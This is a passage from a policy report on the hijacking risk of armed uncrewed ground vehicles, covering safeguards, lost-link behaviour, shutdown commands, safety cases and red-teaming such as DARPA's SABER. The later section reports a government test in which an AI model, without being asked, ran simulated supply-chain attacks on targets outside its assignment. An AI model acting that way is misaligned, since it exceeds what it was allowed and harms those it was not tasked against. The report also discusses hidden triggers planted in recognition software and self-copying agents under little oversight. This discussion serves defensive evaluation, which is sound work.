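| None | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 million |

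The figures are invented, and real safeguards may be much worse than one in 1,000. The South African board found sheared pins in roughly one in five of the army's guns of the type used at Lohatla. A similar fault in a safeguard could go unnoticed until the safeguard is needed.

Even the one-in-20,000 figure is too optimistic when there is an attacker. The 5 per cent is how often a shared cause of failure arises by chance, but an attacker looks for one and triggers it deliberately. If the interlock, the firing zone and the operator's picture all depend on the same onboard computer, an attacker has to defeat only that computer. If one break-in attempt in ten succeeds, about one in ten could lead to a wrong shot, however reliable each safeguard is against ordinary faults.

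The remedy is to make the safeguards depend on different things. A steel stop does not rely on software, an interlock can have its own key and power supply, and an operator can check the target with a drone whose video does not pass through the tank. The Department of Defense similarly suggests that the command to abort a mission may need its own pathway, and it greatly prefers safety built into the design to safety that depends on procedures.

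A saboteur in a workshop could still remove the stop, replace the interlock and alter the software in one visit, leaving the operator's separate view as the only check. The Department wants vehicles to detect tampering with critical parts and be able to abort. But in one of its examples, tamper detection is off during maintenance so that it does not set off the weapon while mechanics are working on it. The vehicle is therefore worst at detecting sabotage during maintenance, when a saboteur could most easily reach it.

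## Does more autonomy make hijacking easier or harder?

Autonomy makes a vehicle harder to hijack by radio but gives an attacker more software to compromise. A vehicle that drives itself can cross a field with its radio almost silent, which leaves an enemy little to jam or imitate. But an attacker may be able to corrupt the software that replaces the driver, and nobody may be watching when that happens. The balance between these two effects differs for driving, searching and firing.

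### The case for needing no link

A remotely operated vehicle needs a working control link whenever it moves. At 20 km/h, it would need that link for a full hour to cross the 20-kilometre zone in which drones search for targets. A vehicle that drives itself and contacts its operator for ten seconds every ten minutes would need the link for only one minute of that hour. The enemy then has far fewer transmissions to detect, and jamming the link between contacts has no effect. Signal delay also no longer affects steering.

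Autonomy can protect a vehicle from forged orders by reducing the kinds of order it has to accept. A remotely driven vehicle has to obey "turn left" and "accelerate" at any moment. One that drives itself could accept only "stop", "return" and "go to the next approved point" until the mission ends. An enemy who captured its control station could then interrupt the mission, but could not steer the vehicle to a place of their choosing. Contacting the vehicle less often is not enough by itself, because a forger needs only one order that the vehicle accepts.

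Supporters of autonomy can also argue that a remote operator is an unreliable safeguard, because the operator can notice trouble only while the link works. The Norwegian researchers froze the operator's video with a simple flood of traffic.

Armed ground robots did poorly in both attack and defence in a war game that RAND analysts ran in late 2020, mainly because operators controlled them by radio, according to an article on Charter 97, a Belarusian news site. In the game, a US infantry company with 11 of the robots, four tanks and 11 infantry fighting vehicles fought a Russian company. A war game reflects its designers' assumptions about jamming, but two Russian vehicles have reportedly had similar trouble outside a simulation.

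### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles, during the war in Syria. Its manufacturer gives a control range of at least 3 kilometres, depending on terrain and weather. In 2018, specialists from a Russian defence ministry research institute reported that it had performed poorly. Operators lost contact with it and had to stay much closer than planned.

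An industry source disagreed and said the vehicle had done well in Syria, but added that developers were working to improve its range, response time and data capacity. That lends some support to the institute's complaints. The institute also had little reason to invent faults in a Russian weapon.

The army accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019 anyway. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, cites a report that Russia has not used it in Ukraine. The link may not be the only reason. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) points out that Russia had too little time before the 2022 invasion to work out how such vehicles should fight alongside other forces.

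### Shturm at Tsentr-2026

Shturm is a much heavier vehicle, a converted T-72 tank with a shortened 125 mm gun for fighting in cities. Operators control it from a second armoured vehicle. Defence24's *Russia is turning T-72s into armoured robots. The development of Shturm* (2026) estimates that this command vehicle controls two or three uncrewed vehicles, with two workstations for each, and has to stay within about 3 kilometres of them. Destroying the command vehicle would put them all out of action.

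Russia showed the system at Tsentr-2026, a large exercise that ended on 3 October 2026. On 2 October the defence ministry announced that it had presented uncrewed vehicles to President Putin and that uncrewed tanks had given fire support to assault units, according to Вести.ru's *Путину продемонстрировали безэкипажные танки на базе Т-72* (2026). The ministry also praised a jam-resistant, multi-channel link but published no test results for it, Centrum.cz (2026) noted. Later that month Yunus-bek Yevkurov, a deputy defence minister, said an uncrewed tank steers, aims and fires as if its crew were inside. He conceded that robots work more slowly than soldiers but said the army should get uncrewed tank units, Interfax (2026) reported.

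Shturm repeatedly lost its radio link to the command vehicle, so the organisers put a driver inside for the demonstration to Putin, and the tank then got stuck in a muddy ditch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's uncrewed robot tank fails during debut military display* (2026). The ministry did not mention any failure. Reports soon appeared in English, French, Polish, Hungarian and Ukrainian, but they are not independent confirmation, because they all lead back to the trade site Defence Blog, which watson's *Ce char russe s'est ridiculisé devant Poutine* (2026) identifies as the first to report the story. Defence Blog relied on unnamed Russian sources and one photograph, and did not establish why the link failed, according to PCWPlus' *Sárba ragadhatott a Putyinnak bemutatott orosz robotharckocsi* (2026).

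The photograph is good evidence that a tank got stuck, but it can't show that a radio link failed. If a driver was on board, it isn't evidence about remote operation either. The claim that the link was lost therefore rests on the unnamed sources, with some indirect support. The armour researcher Andrei Tarasenko said that, as far as he knew, Shturm loses contact behind folds in the terrain because it needs a direct line of sight, according to Geekweek's *Rosyjski robot Szturm ruszył na ćwiczenia. Debiut zakończył w błocie* (2026). Army Recognition's *Russia tests first autonomous T-72 Shturm tank to breach Ukrainian defenses* (2025) also reported that footage of a July 2025 trial showed a crew in one of the supposedly uncrewed tanks.

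The official account and the critics' account could both be true, because a tank can fire from short halts with or without a driver in the hull, and the ministry did not say whether anyone was inside.

If the link did fail, it failed on a Russian training ground, probably without any enemy jamming. Keeping the link would be harder in a city. 24 Канал's *Російський роботизований Т-72 застряг у багнюці під час показових навчань* (2026) points out that buildings and rubble would block the line of sight in the places Shturm was built for. Better driving software would help with this problem, but it would not protect the tank from hijacking through its computers. No hijacking was reported in Syria or at Tsentr-2026.

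### The case for keeping a person on the link

Driving software adds a component that can steer the vehicle, like the computer that the Norwegian researchers added to their THeMIS. If a supplier delivers that component already compromised, an attack through it needs no radio link. Madsen and colleagues point out that the radio silence that hides an autonomous vehicle also prevents a remote security team from noticing the attack or responding to it.

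A remote driver would usually notice a wrong turn within seconds. An autonomous vehicle that reports only every ten minutes could be kilometres away before anyone learned it had left its route. A compromised computer could also send false reports, so the operator might not find out even when a report arrived.

More autonomy also makes capture more damaging. A remotely driven robot contains its keys and control software. An autonomous one may also contain maps, mission rules and the recognition software, which would help an enemy design decoys or patterns to mislead it.

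Finally, a single flaw can affect every vehicle that runs the same software. Suppose an army has 100 vehicles. If the enemy has to attack each one separately and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the army loses five on average, and the chance of losing more than 15 is below one in 20,000. If the enemy instead has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw that works on all of them, the average loss is the same, but the army could lose all 100.

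Buying software from two suppliers is only a partial remedy. If each product equips half the fleet and has its own 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, the most likely disaster shrinks to 50 vehicles, but the chance that at least one half is vulnerable rises to almost 10 per cent. An army might still prefer this, since it could keep fighting with the other half.

Remotely operated fleets can also fail together. Trench Art (2026) reports that a collapse of Russian communications in February 2026 grounded many drones at once and allowed Ukrainian armoured vehicles to attack in the open. Ukraine had a similar problem in October, when somebody capped the speed of its Starshield terminals. These failures stop machines, and operators notice them quickly. But a flaw in driving or recognition software could stay hidden until an enemy uses it, and could turn the vehicles against their owners.

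The two sides mostly have different enemies in mind. Autonomy makes a vehicle much less vulnerable to a nearby unit with a jammer, but may make it much more vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service that can get into a supplier. An army at war with a major power has to expect both kinds of attack.

### When the link fails

What an enemy achieves by jamming depends on how the vehicle responds to a lost link. A link can fail in only one direction, as Centrum.cz explains. The vehicle may stop receiving orders while its sensors and engine work normally, or it may keep receiving orders while its operator has no picture. In the second case, a vehicle that checks only for incoming orders would carry on as if the link were working. Designers can prevent this by having the control station regularly confirm that video is arriving, and having the vehicle treat a missing confirmation as a lost link.

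Each of the usual responses gives something to an enemy who forces it on the vehicle:

| Lost-link behaviour | What an enemy gains | What commanders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A stationary target, or a vehicle to capture | The mission, and perhaps a road that the vehicle now blocks |
| Retreat | A cheap way to turn back an attack, and perhaps a trail to the vehicle's base | The ground the vehicle has crossed |
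| Finish the assigned movement | Little at first, but nobody can correct a vehicle that has gone astray | The ability to change the plan or recall the vehicle |
| Keep fighting | A weapon that fires without a person's judgement, which decoys may mislead | Control over whom the vehicle attacks |
| Disable itself | The loss of a vehicle without firing a shot | The vehicle, even if the link failed by accident |

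Stopping is the safest choice for civilians and friendly troops nearby, but near the front it may mean losing the vehicle. A crew can try to free or repair its tank, while an uncrewed tank has to wait for help, and drones may find it first.

Rostec, the Russian state arms group, says its Impuls-M ground robot returns to base when it loses contact with its operator (Life.ru, 2026). Retreating suits a supply robot, which can try again later, but it is less suitable in an assault, because an enemy with enough jammers could send the whole attack home. The vehicle also needs to know its position to find the way back, and an enemy who can falsify that position might lead it somewhere else. Iran claims to have captured an American RQ-170 drone in a similar way.

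A jammer gains the least if the vehicle finishes its movement after losing contact, and this ability is the main military attraction of autonomous driving. But friendly troops may have moved into the vehicle's path, or the commander may have called off the attack. Having the vehicle drive only to the next covered position and wait there reduces these risks. Even in two minutes without contact, Shturm would travel 1.3 kilometres at its reported top speed of 40 km/h.

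A machine that nobody can direct can harm people far from the battle. Ukraine confirmed that one of its naval drones caused an explosion in the Romanian port of Constanța after Russian jamming made it lose control, according to Defence Blog.

The most dangerous choice is to let the vehicle keep fighting after it loses its link. Jamming would then let the software fire without human approval, even though the commander had wanted a person to approve every shot. An enemy might jam the link deliberately if civilians or its opponents' troops, such as Ukrainian or American soldiers, were nearby and the software could mistake them for targets. Centrum.cz notes that losing the link and passing the decision to fire to a computer are separate events. An army can let a vehicle keep driving after a failure and still lock its gun.

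Self-disablement protects secrets in a captured vehicle, but a vehicle can also disable itself by accident. Suppose a vehicle loses contact ten times a day because of hills and buildings, and one interruption in 100 lasts longer than its timer allows. It would disable itself about once every ten days without any enemy action. Erasing the secret keys is a form of self-disablement that is easier to reverse, since the owner can load new ones after recovering the vehicle.

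A vehicle could behave differently in different places, stopping immediately in a village but driving on to cover in an empty field. Varying the settings between missions would also make it harder for an enemy who has captured one vehicle to predict what the others will do.

### The order to shut down

A remote shutdown command would let an army stop a vehicle that an enemy had hijacked or whose software had failed. It would also be an obvious target, because anyone who could send it could disable the vehicle. There seem to be no published tests of such a command on an armed ground vehicle under attack, so arguments about its design rest on general engineering principles.

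A remote shutdown can work in two ways. In one, the vehicle keeps operating until it receives a shutdown order, so an enemy who has hijacked it can jam the order and keep control. In the other, the vehicle operates only while it receives regular permission, so jamming shuts it down. Regular permission is better for the gun, where a wrong shot is worse than no shot. For driving, a shutdown order combined with a sensible response to a lost link loses fewer vehicles to ordinary radio trouble.

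The receiver for the command should be separate from the main computer, with its own key and its own connection to the engine and firing circuit. Otherwise a compromised computer could ignore the command or fake one. The receiver has to listen all the time, but it doesn't have to transmit, so it can work without revealing the vehicle's position.

The army can also require several people to sign the order. Suppose three officers each hold a key, an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any one key, and each officer is out of reach 10 per cent of the time. If these events are independent, the results are:

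| Signatures required | Chance that the enemy can shut down the vehicle | Chance that the officers cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two of the three keys is a reasonable compromise with these invented figures. But if all three officers work in the same headquarters, one raid could capture every key, and one broken antenna could cut off all three officers.

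Separate keys for each vehicle would limit the damage further. A single order that stops the entire fleet would deal quickly with a flaw that all the vehicles share, but it would also create another shared flaw. An army could require more signatures for this order than for stopping one vehicle. Shutdown functions that manufacturers keep for themselves raise the same concern, so an army that buys a vehicle should find out whether the supplier, or anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems, can stop it.

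The effect of the stop command matters as much as its security. Madsen and colleagues warn that switching off one computer can stop other parts from working and make the vehicle crash. The vehicle can avoid this by locking its gun, braking and then cutting its engine. This sequence is also reversible, so an enemy who abuses the command delays the vehicle instead of destroying it. But a station that an enemy may have captured should not be able to restart the vehicle. One option is to allow the engine to be restarted remotely with a second key, but require someone at the vehicle to unlock the gun.

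### Driving, searching and firing

For driving, autonomy probably lowers the overall risk. It removes the need for a constant link, which Uran-9 and Shturm reportedly could not maintain, and it lets the vehicle refuse detailed steering orders from outside. But it raises the risk from false position data, misleading sensor readings and compromised software, so the benefit depends on keeping the driving computer separate from fire control. Even a hijacker who can steer an uncrewed tank but not fire its gun could use its weight of more than 40 tonnes to run people over, or drive it to the enemy.

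Automating the search has mixed effects. Sending the operator only cropped images, as the RACER vehicles did at Fort Knox, needs much less radio traffic than continuous video and gives a jammer less to interrupt. But it makes a decoy or a missed vehicle harder for the operator to notice. A single pattern or hidden trigger could mislead every vehicle that uses the same software. Searching by software is safest when it adds to the operator's own view, for example from a drone with its own link, and most dangerous when it replaces that view.

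Letting the software fire by itself raises the hijacking risk, because an attacker who controls the software no longer has to deceive an operator. The advantage is that jamming can't stop the vehicle from firing. An army that keeps a person in charge of every shot has to accept that some of its vehicles will be unable to fire when jammed.

Defence against drones is the hardest case, because the vehicle may be destroyed while it waits for approval. An army could allow automatic fire only at small flying objects at short range, and fit a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel pointing upwards. But on a slope, the stop may not be enough. If it holds the barrel at least 10 degrees above the hull and the tank is facing down a 15-degree slope, the gun can still point 5 degrees below the horizon, where people may be standing. A higher stop would prevent this, but the turret could not then hit drones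 that come in low.

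## What evidence would show that a vehicle is secure enough to field?

No single test can show that a vehicle is secure enough to field, so an army needs a written argument that names the intended use, the attackers it expects and the evidence that each safeguard holds against them. Trials, red teams, proofs and simulations support different parts of that argument, and most of this evidence loses value when the vehicle or its attackers change. No army appears to have published such an argument for an armed ground vehicle.

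### What a safety and security case contains

Engineers call the argument a safety and security case. It has five parts:

- **The claim**, tied to a stated use. "The vehicle is secure" is too vague for anyone to check. "On supply routes behind our own lines, nobody outside the unit can steer the vehicle" is specific enough.
- **The hazards and attackers**, meaning the outcomes the army wants to prevent, who might try to cause them, and what access and time they would have.
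- **The argument**, which explains why the safeguards would stop those attackers.
- **The evidence** for each step of the argument.
- **The conditions that void the case**, such as a new turret or a different kind of mission.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops about autonomous systems, warns that an argument that a system is secure is useful only in the context it was written for, including the attackers it assumed. A security argument for a vehicle that clears mines within sight of its operator would not cover the same vehicle on a night raid.

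Attackers also change how engineers look for hazards. In an ordinary safety analysis, engineers estimate how often parts will break and treat an unnecessary emergency stop as almost harmless. But an attacker can use one to strand the vehicle, as on the Norwegian THeMIS. Analysts can allow for this by working out what happens if each important command arrives without reason, fails to arrive, arrives late or lasts too long. They then ask who could cause each of these failures on purpose.

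### One claim, worked through

The claim "a captured control station cannot make the vehicle fire" is false if one station controls everything, because the station's keys are genuine. Suppose instead that a commander elsewhere has a separate device, and the gun's interlock lets current into the firing circuit only after it receives a message from that device. The assumed attacker is an enemy soldier who holds a working, unlocked station that nobody has reported missing.

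| What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The station does not contain the commander's key | Testers take several stations apart and find no key | A copy of the key in a backup file |
| The interlock blocks the current until the commander's message arrives | A proof of the interlock's program, and measurements on the real circuit | Current without the message, for example in maintenance mode |
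| The station cannot alter the interlock | A red team that controls the station and the main computer tries for weeks and fails | A software update that reaches the interlock through the station |
| The enemy does not get the commander's device as well | Inspections of where units keep both devices in the field | A unit that carries both in one vehicle |
| The commander refuses the thief's request | Trials that mix false requests with genuine ones | Commanders who approve some of the false ones |

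The last row is the hardest to support, because a thief could point the gun at a believable target and ask for approval. Suppose a trial found that commanders approve 4 per cent of false requests. If the requests were independent, a thief who asked ten times would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one approved. The army could set the interlock to lock the gun after two refusals, or require commanders to speak to the operator before approving a shot.

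An accurate claim would therefore be only that a captured station cannot make the vehicle fire unless a second person approves the shot. Even if that were true, the thief could still drive the vehicle away.

### What clean trials can prove

Trials are good at measuring ordinary failures. Suppose a vehicle completes n independent trials without a failure, and p is the chance of failure in each one. The chance of so many clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95 per cent upper bound at the value of p for which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

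(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, testers would see a run with no failures less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time at 30 minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30 minutes |
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 15 hours |
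| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 hours |

As the first row shows, one successful demonstration, like the simulated hit at Fort Knox, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Even one failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers who drive the same dry course 3,000 times learn little about how the vehicle performs in mud. No army could confirm by trials alone that three safeguards fail together only once in a billion demands, since that would take about three billion trials. Engineers have to show by other means that the safeguards share no weakness.

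### Why the bound says little about an attacker

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations the vehicle will meet later. That is reasonable for rain or worn parts, but an attacker can choose a situation the trials did not cover.

Suppose the recognition software contains a hidden trigger, and the mark that sets it off appears in only one situation in 10,000. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 randomly chosen trials would never include the mark. The testers would then correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but an enemy who painted the mark on every tank would succeed every time.

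Trials provide evidence of security against attackers if each trial is a serious attempt to break in. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is probably below about 10 per cent. This estimate applies only to attackers with skills, time and access similar to the testers'.

Testers can also search deliberately for the worst case. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, describes OpenSBT, an open-source program that looks for simulated situations in which automated driving fails. Its developers tried it on emergency braking in two simulators, one of them with the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO. As a next step, the white paper proposes using the same search to find jamming or spoofing that disrupts a drone's navigation or target recognition.

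Simulation can also mislead testers. In Woo and Lee's experiment, the pattern that worked best on a simulated car did worse than another on a real street. It therefore makes sense to use simulation to choose which attacks to try on the real vehicle, but to reserve some outdoor tests for attacks that did badly in simulation.

Proofs do not depend on which attacks the testers choose, but so far they work mainly for small programs such as seL4. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that DARPA has launched CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that proofs can support the results. According to DARPA, current systems built around machine learning typically have weak assurance. For now, evidence that a vehicle's recognition software is secure enough therefore has to come mostly from trials and red teams.

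### What a red team's failure is worth

A red team that breaks in proves that a weakness exists. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on the team's skill, time and access, so a safety and security case should record all three. The HACMS result was impressive because the attackers failed despite having the helicopter's source code and control of one partition. A week of failed attempts from outside would have been much weaker evidence.

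*AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on hidden backdoors in AI systems, recommends separate red-team exercises for cybersecurity and machine learning specialists because few teams have both skills. According to the report, cybersecurity red teams typically lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while machine learning specialists may lack the methods of a foreign intelligence service. Separate exercises are practical, but they might miss an attack that combines these skills, such as breaking into a supplier's network to plant a hidden trigger in its training images.

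Two teams that test a vehicle separately can help estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 and the other 10, and six are the same. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

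### SABER: attacking the software that drives

DARPA's SABER programme is the most ambitious public plan to test military AI this way. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, its manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective bidders that nobody had yet combined physical tricks, attacks on machine learning, hacking and electronic warfare as a military red team would need to. SABER is meant to build a red team that can combine them.

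In its first exercise, developers try to get an autonomous ground vehicle across difficult terrain to a goal as fast as possible, while the red team tries to slow it down by interfering with its perception. The exercise lasts nine months, with experiments of at least a week in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the later ones. A second exercise repeats the process with drones.

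DARPA's call for proposals (2025) says the red team will start without passwords, hidden access or a copy of the vehicle's recognition software. DARPA's later *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the experiments will cover several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. Comparing results across these levels could show how much an enemy gains from stealing the software, which matters because a vehicle may be captured.

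DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. The goal is to raise R by 40 per cent over the baseline by the ninth month.

The score can rise without the vehicle performing any worse. Suppose the three weights are equal, the first attack slows the vehicle to 80 per cent of its normal speed, and T and C are both 0.5. R is then 1.67. The red team could reach its 40 per cent goal either by slowing the vehicle to 29 per cent of normal speed or by leaving the speed at 80 per cent and roughly halving the time and cost. An army deciding whether to field the vehicle would need to see speed, time and cost separately.

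The rules leave out most of what this report calls hijacking. The red team may corrupt the recognition software so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. The rules also exclude cyberattacks on the command posts. Attacks like the false brake messages on the THeMIS, or the capture of a control station, would therefore not count. Even an excellent result for the vehicle would support only the claim that it resists misdirection. DARPA is not paying for defences, though the red team will tell the vehicle's developers what it learns.

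No results seem to have been published so far. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract dated 1 February 2026, according to the award notice in SAM Daily (2026). The government agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of fixing a price, partly because there was little or no past work to base an estimate on. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the programme's 24 months began in February, the ground exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027. The public may never see the details, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and any publication needs DARPA's approval.

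DARPA calls RACER, its off-road driving software, "ready for transition" and invites private investors to take part. One SABER bidder asked a question that assumed RACER would be the ground vehicle under attack, and DARPA's answer did not correct the assumption. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that thorough red-teaming should come before full-scale deployment of uncrewed ground vehicles. Supply runs or further trials with soldiers need not wait for SABER, but arming the vehicles for combat based on driving tests alone would ignore that advice.

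### Who does the testing

American weapons go through two broad kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, soldiers use the weapon in realistic conditions.

On 9 December 2024 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approved a general instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). He also approved a manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual also applies to systems that the military buys outside its normal process, a likely route for cheap robots. In February 2025 another office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The office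 responsible for developmental testing concedes on its web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools are still emerging.

These documents did not provide the people or places needed to carry out the tests. Weeks after the guidebook appeared, Bastian said that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and that the teams had no testing ground. Testers of AI security also lacked an established sequence of steps like the one used in cybersecurity testing, which runs from understanding a weapon's requirements to a full simulated attack.

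The 2025 staff cuts at DOT&E, the independent test office, may harm outside scrutiny of test results more than the testing itself. The armed services can still run their own tests, as the Army did on the Stryker Dragoon, but the public learned of that vehicle's weaknesses from DOT&E. The cuts also affect the SABER programme, because DOT&E is one of its partners.

### Testing by fighting in Ukraine

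Ukrainian developers often change their machines within weeks as Russian methods change, which leaves no time for thousands of trials of each version. Much of the testing happens in combat, which has an advantage over a test range because the machines face a real enemy.

A large number of missions can make this evidence look stronger than it is. If none of Ukraine's 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026 had ended in a hijacking, the upper bound on the hijacking rate would be about 1 in 10,500 missions. But that rate depends mostly on how often Russia tried. If Russian troops attempted ten hijackings that month and all failed, the upper bound on an attempt's chance of success would be 26 per cent.

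Nobody outside the two armies knows how many hijackings were attempted. The missions also involved many different models and software versions, so the evidence for any one of them is even weaker. Combat use provides better evidence of how vehicles cope with mud, broken tracks and everyday jamming than of how well they resist hijacking.

### Retesting after each update

An update does not cancel all the evidence. Which parts survive depends on what changed:

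| Change | Evidence the army needs again | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New driving software | Driving trials, tests with false sensor data | Proof of the interlock, if the new software cannot reach it |
| Retrained recognition software | Recognition trials, searches for hidden triggers | Tests of the control link and interlock |
| New camera or weapon | Tests of the internal network, and of fire control for a new weapon | Tests of the control link, unless the new part has its own radio |
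| New control station | Tests with a captured station | Driving trials |

Full retesting is too slow for software that changes weekly. Ten vehicles running day and night would need more than six days to complete 3,000 half-hour trials. An army can test thoroughly and still update quickly by putting the interlock, its key and the firing circuit in a small separate unit that rarely changes. The driving software can then change often without affecting the evidence about the gun. The army also has to check that vehicles in the field run the version it tested, or the results may not apply to them.

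Some retesting can be automated. The Pentagon's information systems agency recently chose a product from the company AttackIQ to continuously imitate enemy methods on military networks, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Selects AttackIQ as DOD Enterprise Platform for Adversarial Exposure Validation*. A vehicle's owner could similarly keep a copy of the vehicle's electronics on a workbench and repeat every known attack on it after each update. This would show whether an old weakness had returned, but finding new ones would still take a red team.

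### How long the evidence lasts as AI improves

A red team's failure to break in becomes less reassuring as attackers get better tools. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that the length of task leading models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles about every 4.2 months. The estimate draws on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. At that pace, task length would grow about sevenfold in a year and fiftyfold over SABER's 24 months. The tests do not involve vehicles, and an attacker may still need to get a radio or a person close to one. But the results suggest that a two-year-old red-team report could greatly underestimate what an attacker can do with software.

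In a newer test, the institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The model completed a simulated supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates reflect how the models behave as well as how capable they are. Still, an attack through a supplier could reach many vehicles at once.

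Armies want such tools too. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* relays a report by The Intercept, based on leaked documents, about a US Army project called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its software agents would copy themselves from device to device, find a target and disable it with little human oversight. They are also meant to work on systems with no network connection. The project is at an early stage, and in October 2026 the Army narrowed 65 proposals to five. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command already uses AI agents for defence and attack, and that a human currently checks all their work.

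If an enemy built something like ECHOTRIBBLE, it would undermine any security case that relies on radio silence to cut malicious software off from its controllers. An infected maintenance laptop could transfer the agent to the vehicle, where the agent would need no further instructions.

Other evidence stays valid longer. A correct proof remains correct as attackers improve, although they may find a way around its assumptions. AI that is good at finding software bugs does not make a secret key easier to guess, and no software can move a steel stop. The claims about the gun should therefore rest on these protections as far as possible.

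For everything else, the security case needs an expiry date. There seems to be no agreed period for armed vehicles, but if the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, it almost triples in six months. Before the case expires, a red team could attack the vehicle again using the newest AI models, the source code and the design documents. An enemy would have to steal the code and documents first, so the owner has a chance to find flaws earlier. This helps only if repairs reach the vehicles before the enemy finds the same flaws.

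## Who decides that a vehicle may be fielded, and under what rules?

National governments decide whether to field uncrewed combat vehicles. No international body approves them, and no treaty sets rules specifically for them. In the United States, a weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials only if it can choose and attack targets by itself. A remotely driven tank that an enemy could easily hijack may therefore get less attention from senior officials than a well-protected autonomous one.

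### The American path

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. When the Pentagon revised it, Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the subject, stressed that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

A programme must first determine whether its vehicle is an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon has defined since 2012 as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under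 secretary for research and engineering. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive these reviews but not the separate legal review.

The Pentagon exempts several kinds of weapon. Applied to the vehicles in question, the rules appear to work like this:

| Vehicle or turret | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Remotely operated robot with a machine gun | No, because a person selects every target |
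| Vehicle that searches by itself but needs approval for each shot, like those at Fort Knox | No, unless it also has a mode in which it can attack by itself |
| Supervised turret that shoots down drones by itself to protect an uncrewed vehicle | No, if it attacks only objects |
| The same turret, if it can also attack soldiers by itself | Yes |
| Uncrewed tank that finds and attacks other tanks by itself | Yes |

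If only software limits an exempt turret to drones, an attacker who changes the software could turn it on people.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's design rules. The Pentagon requires safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. An unintended engagement means using force against people or things the operators did not mean to attack. Testing has to give confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures.

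The Pentagon also recognises that attackers can cause failures. Its 2012 list of causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists published, already included enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of suppliers. The full definition of failure adds jamming, spoofing and decoys. If a vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon loses its link, the weapon must not select new targets by itself. This rules out the most dangerous response to a lost link, which is to keep fighting.

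The directive does not specify how long a vehicle should withstand a red team or how much access the testers should have, so two programmes could both claim "appropriate" cybersecurity after very different tests.

### Pressure to change the directive and move faster

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

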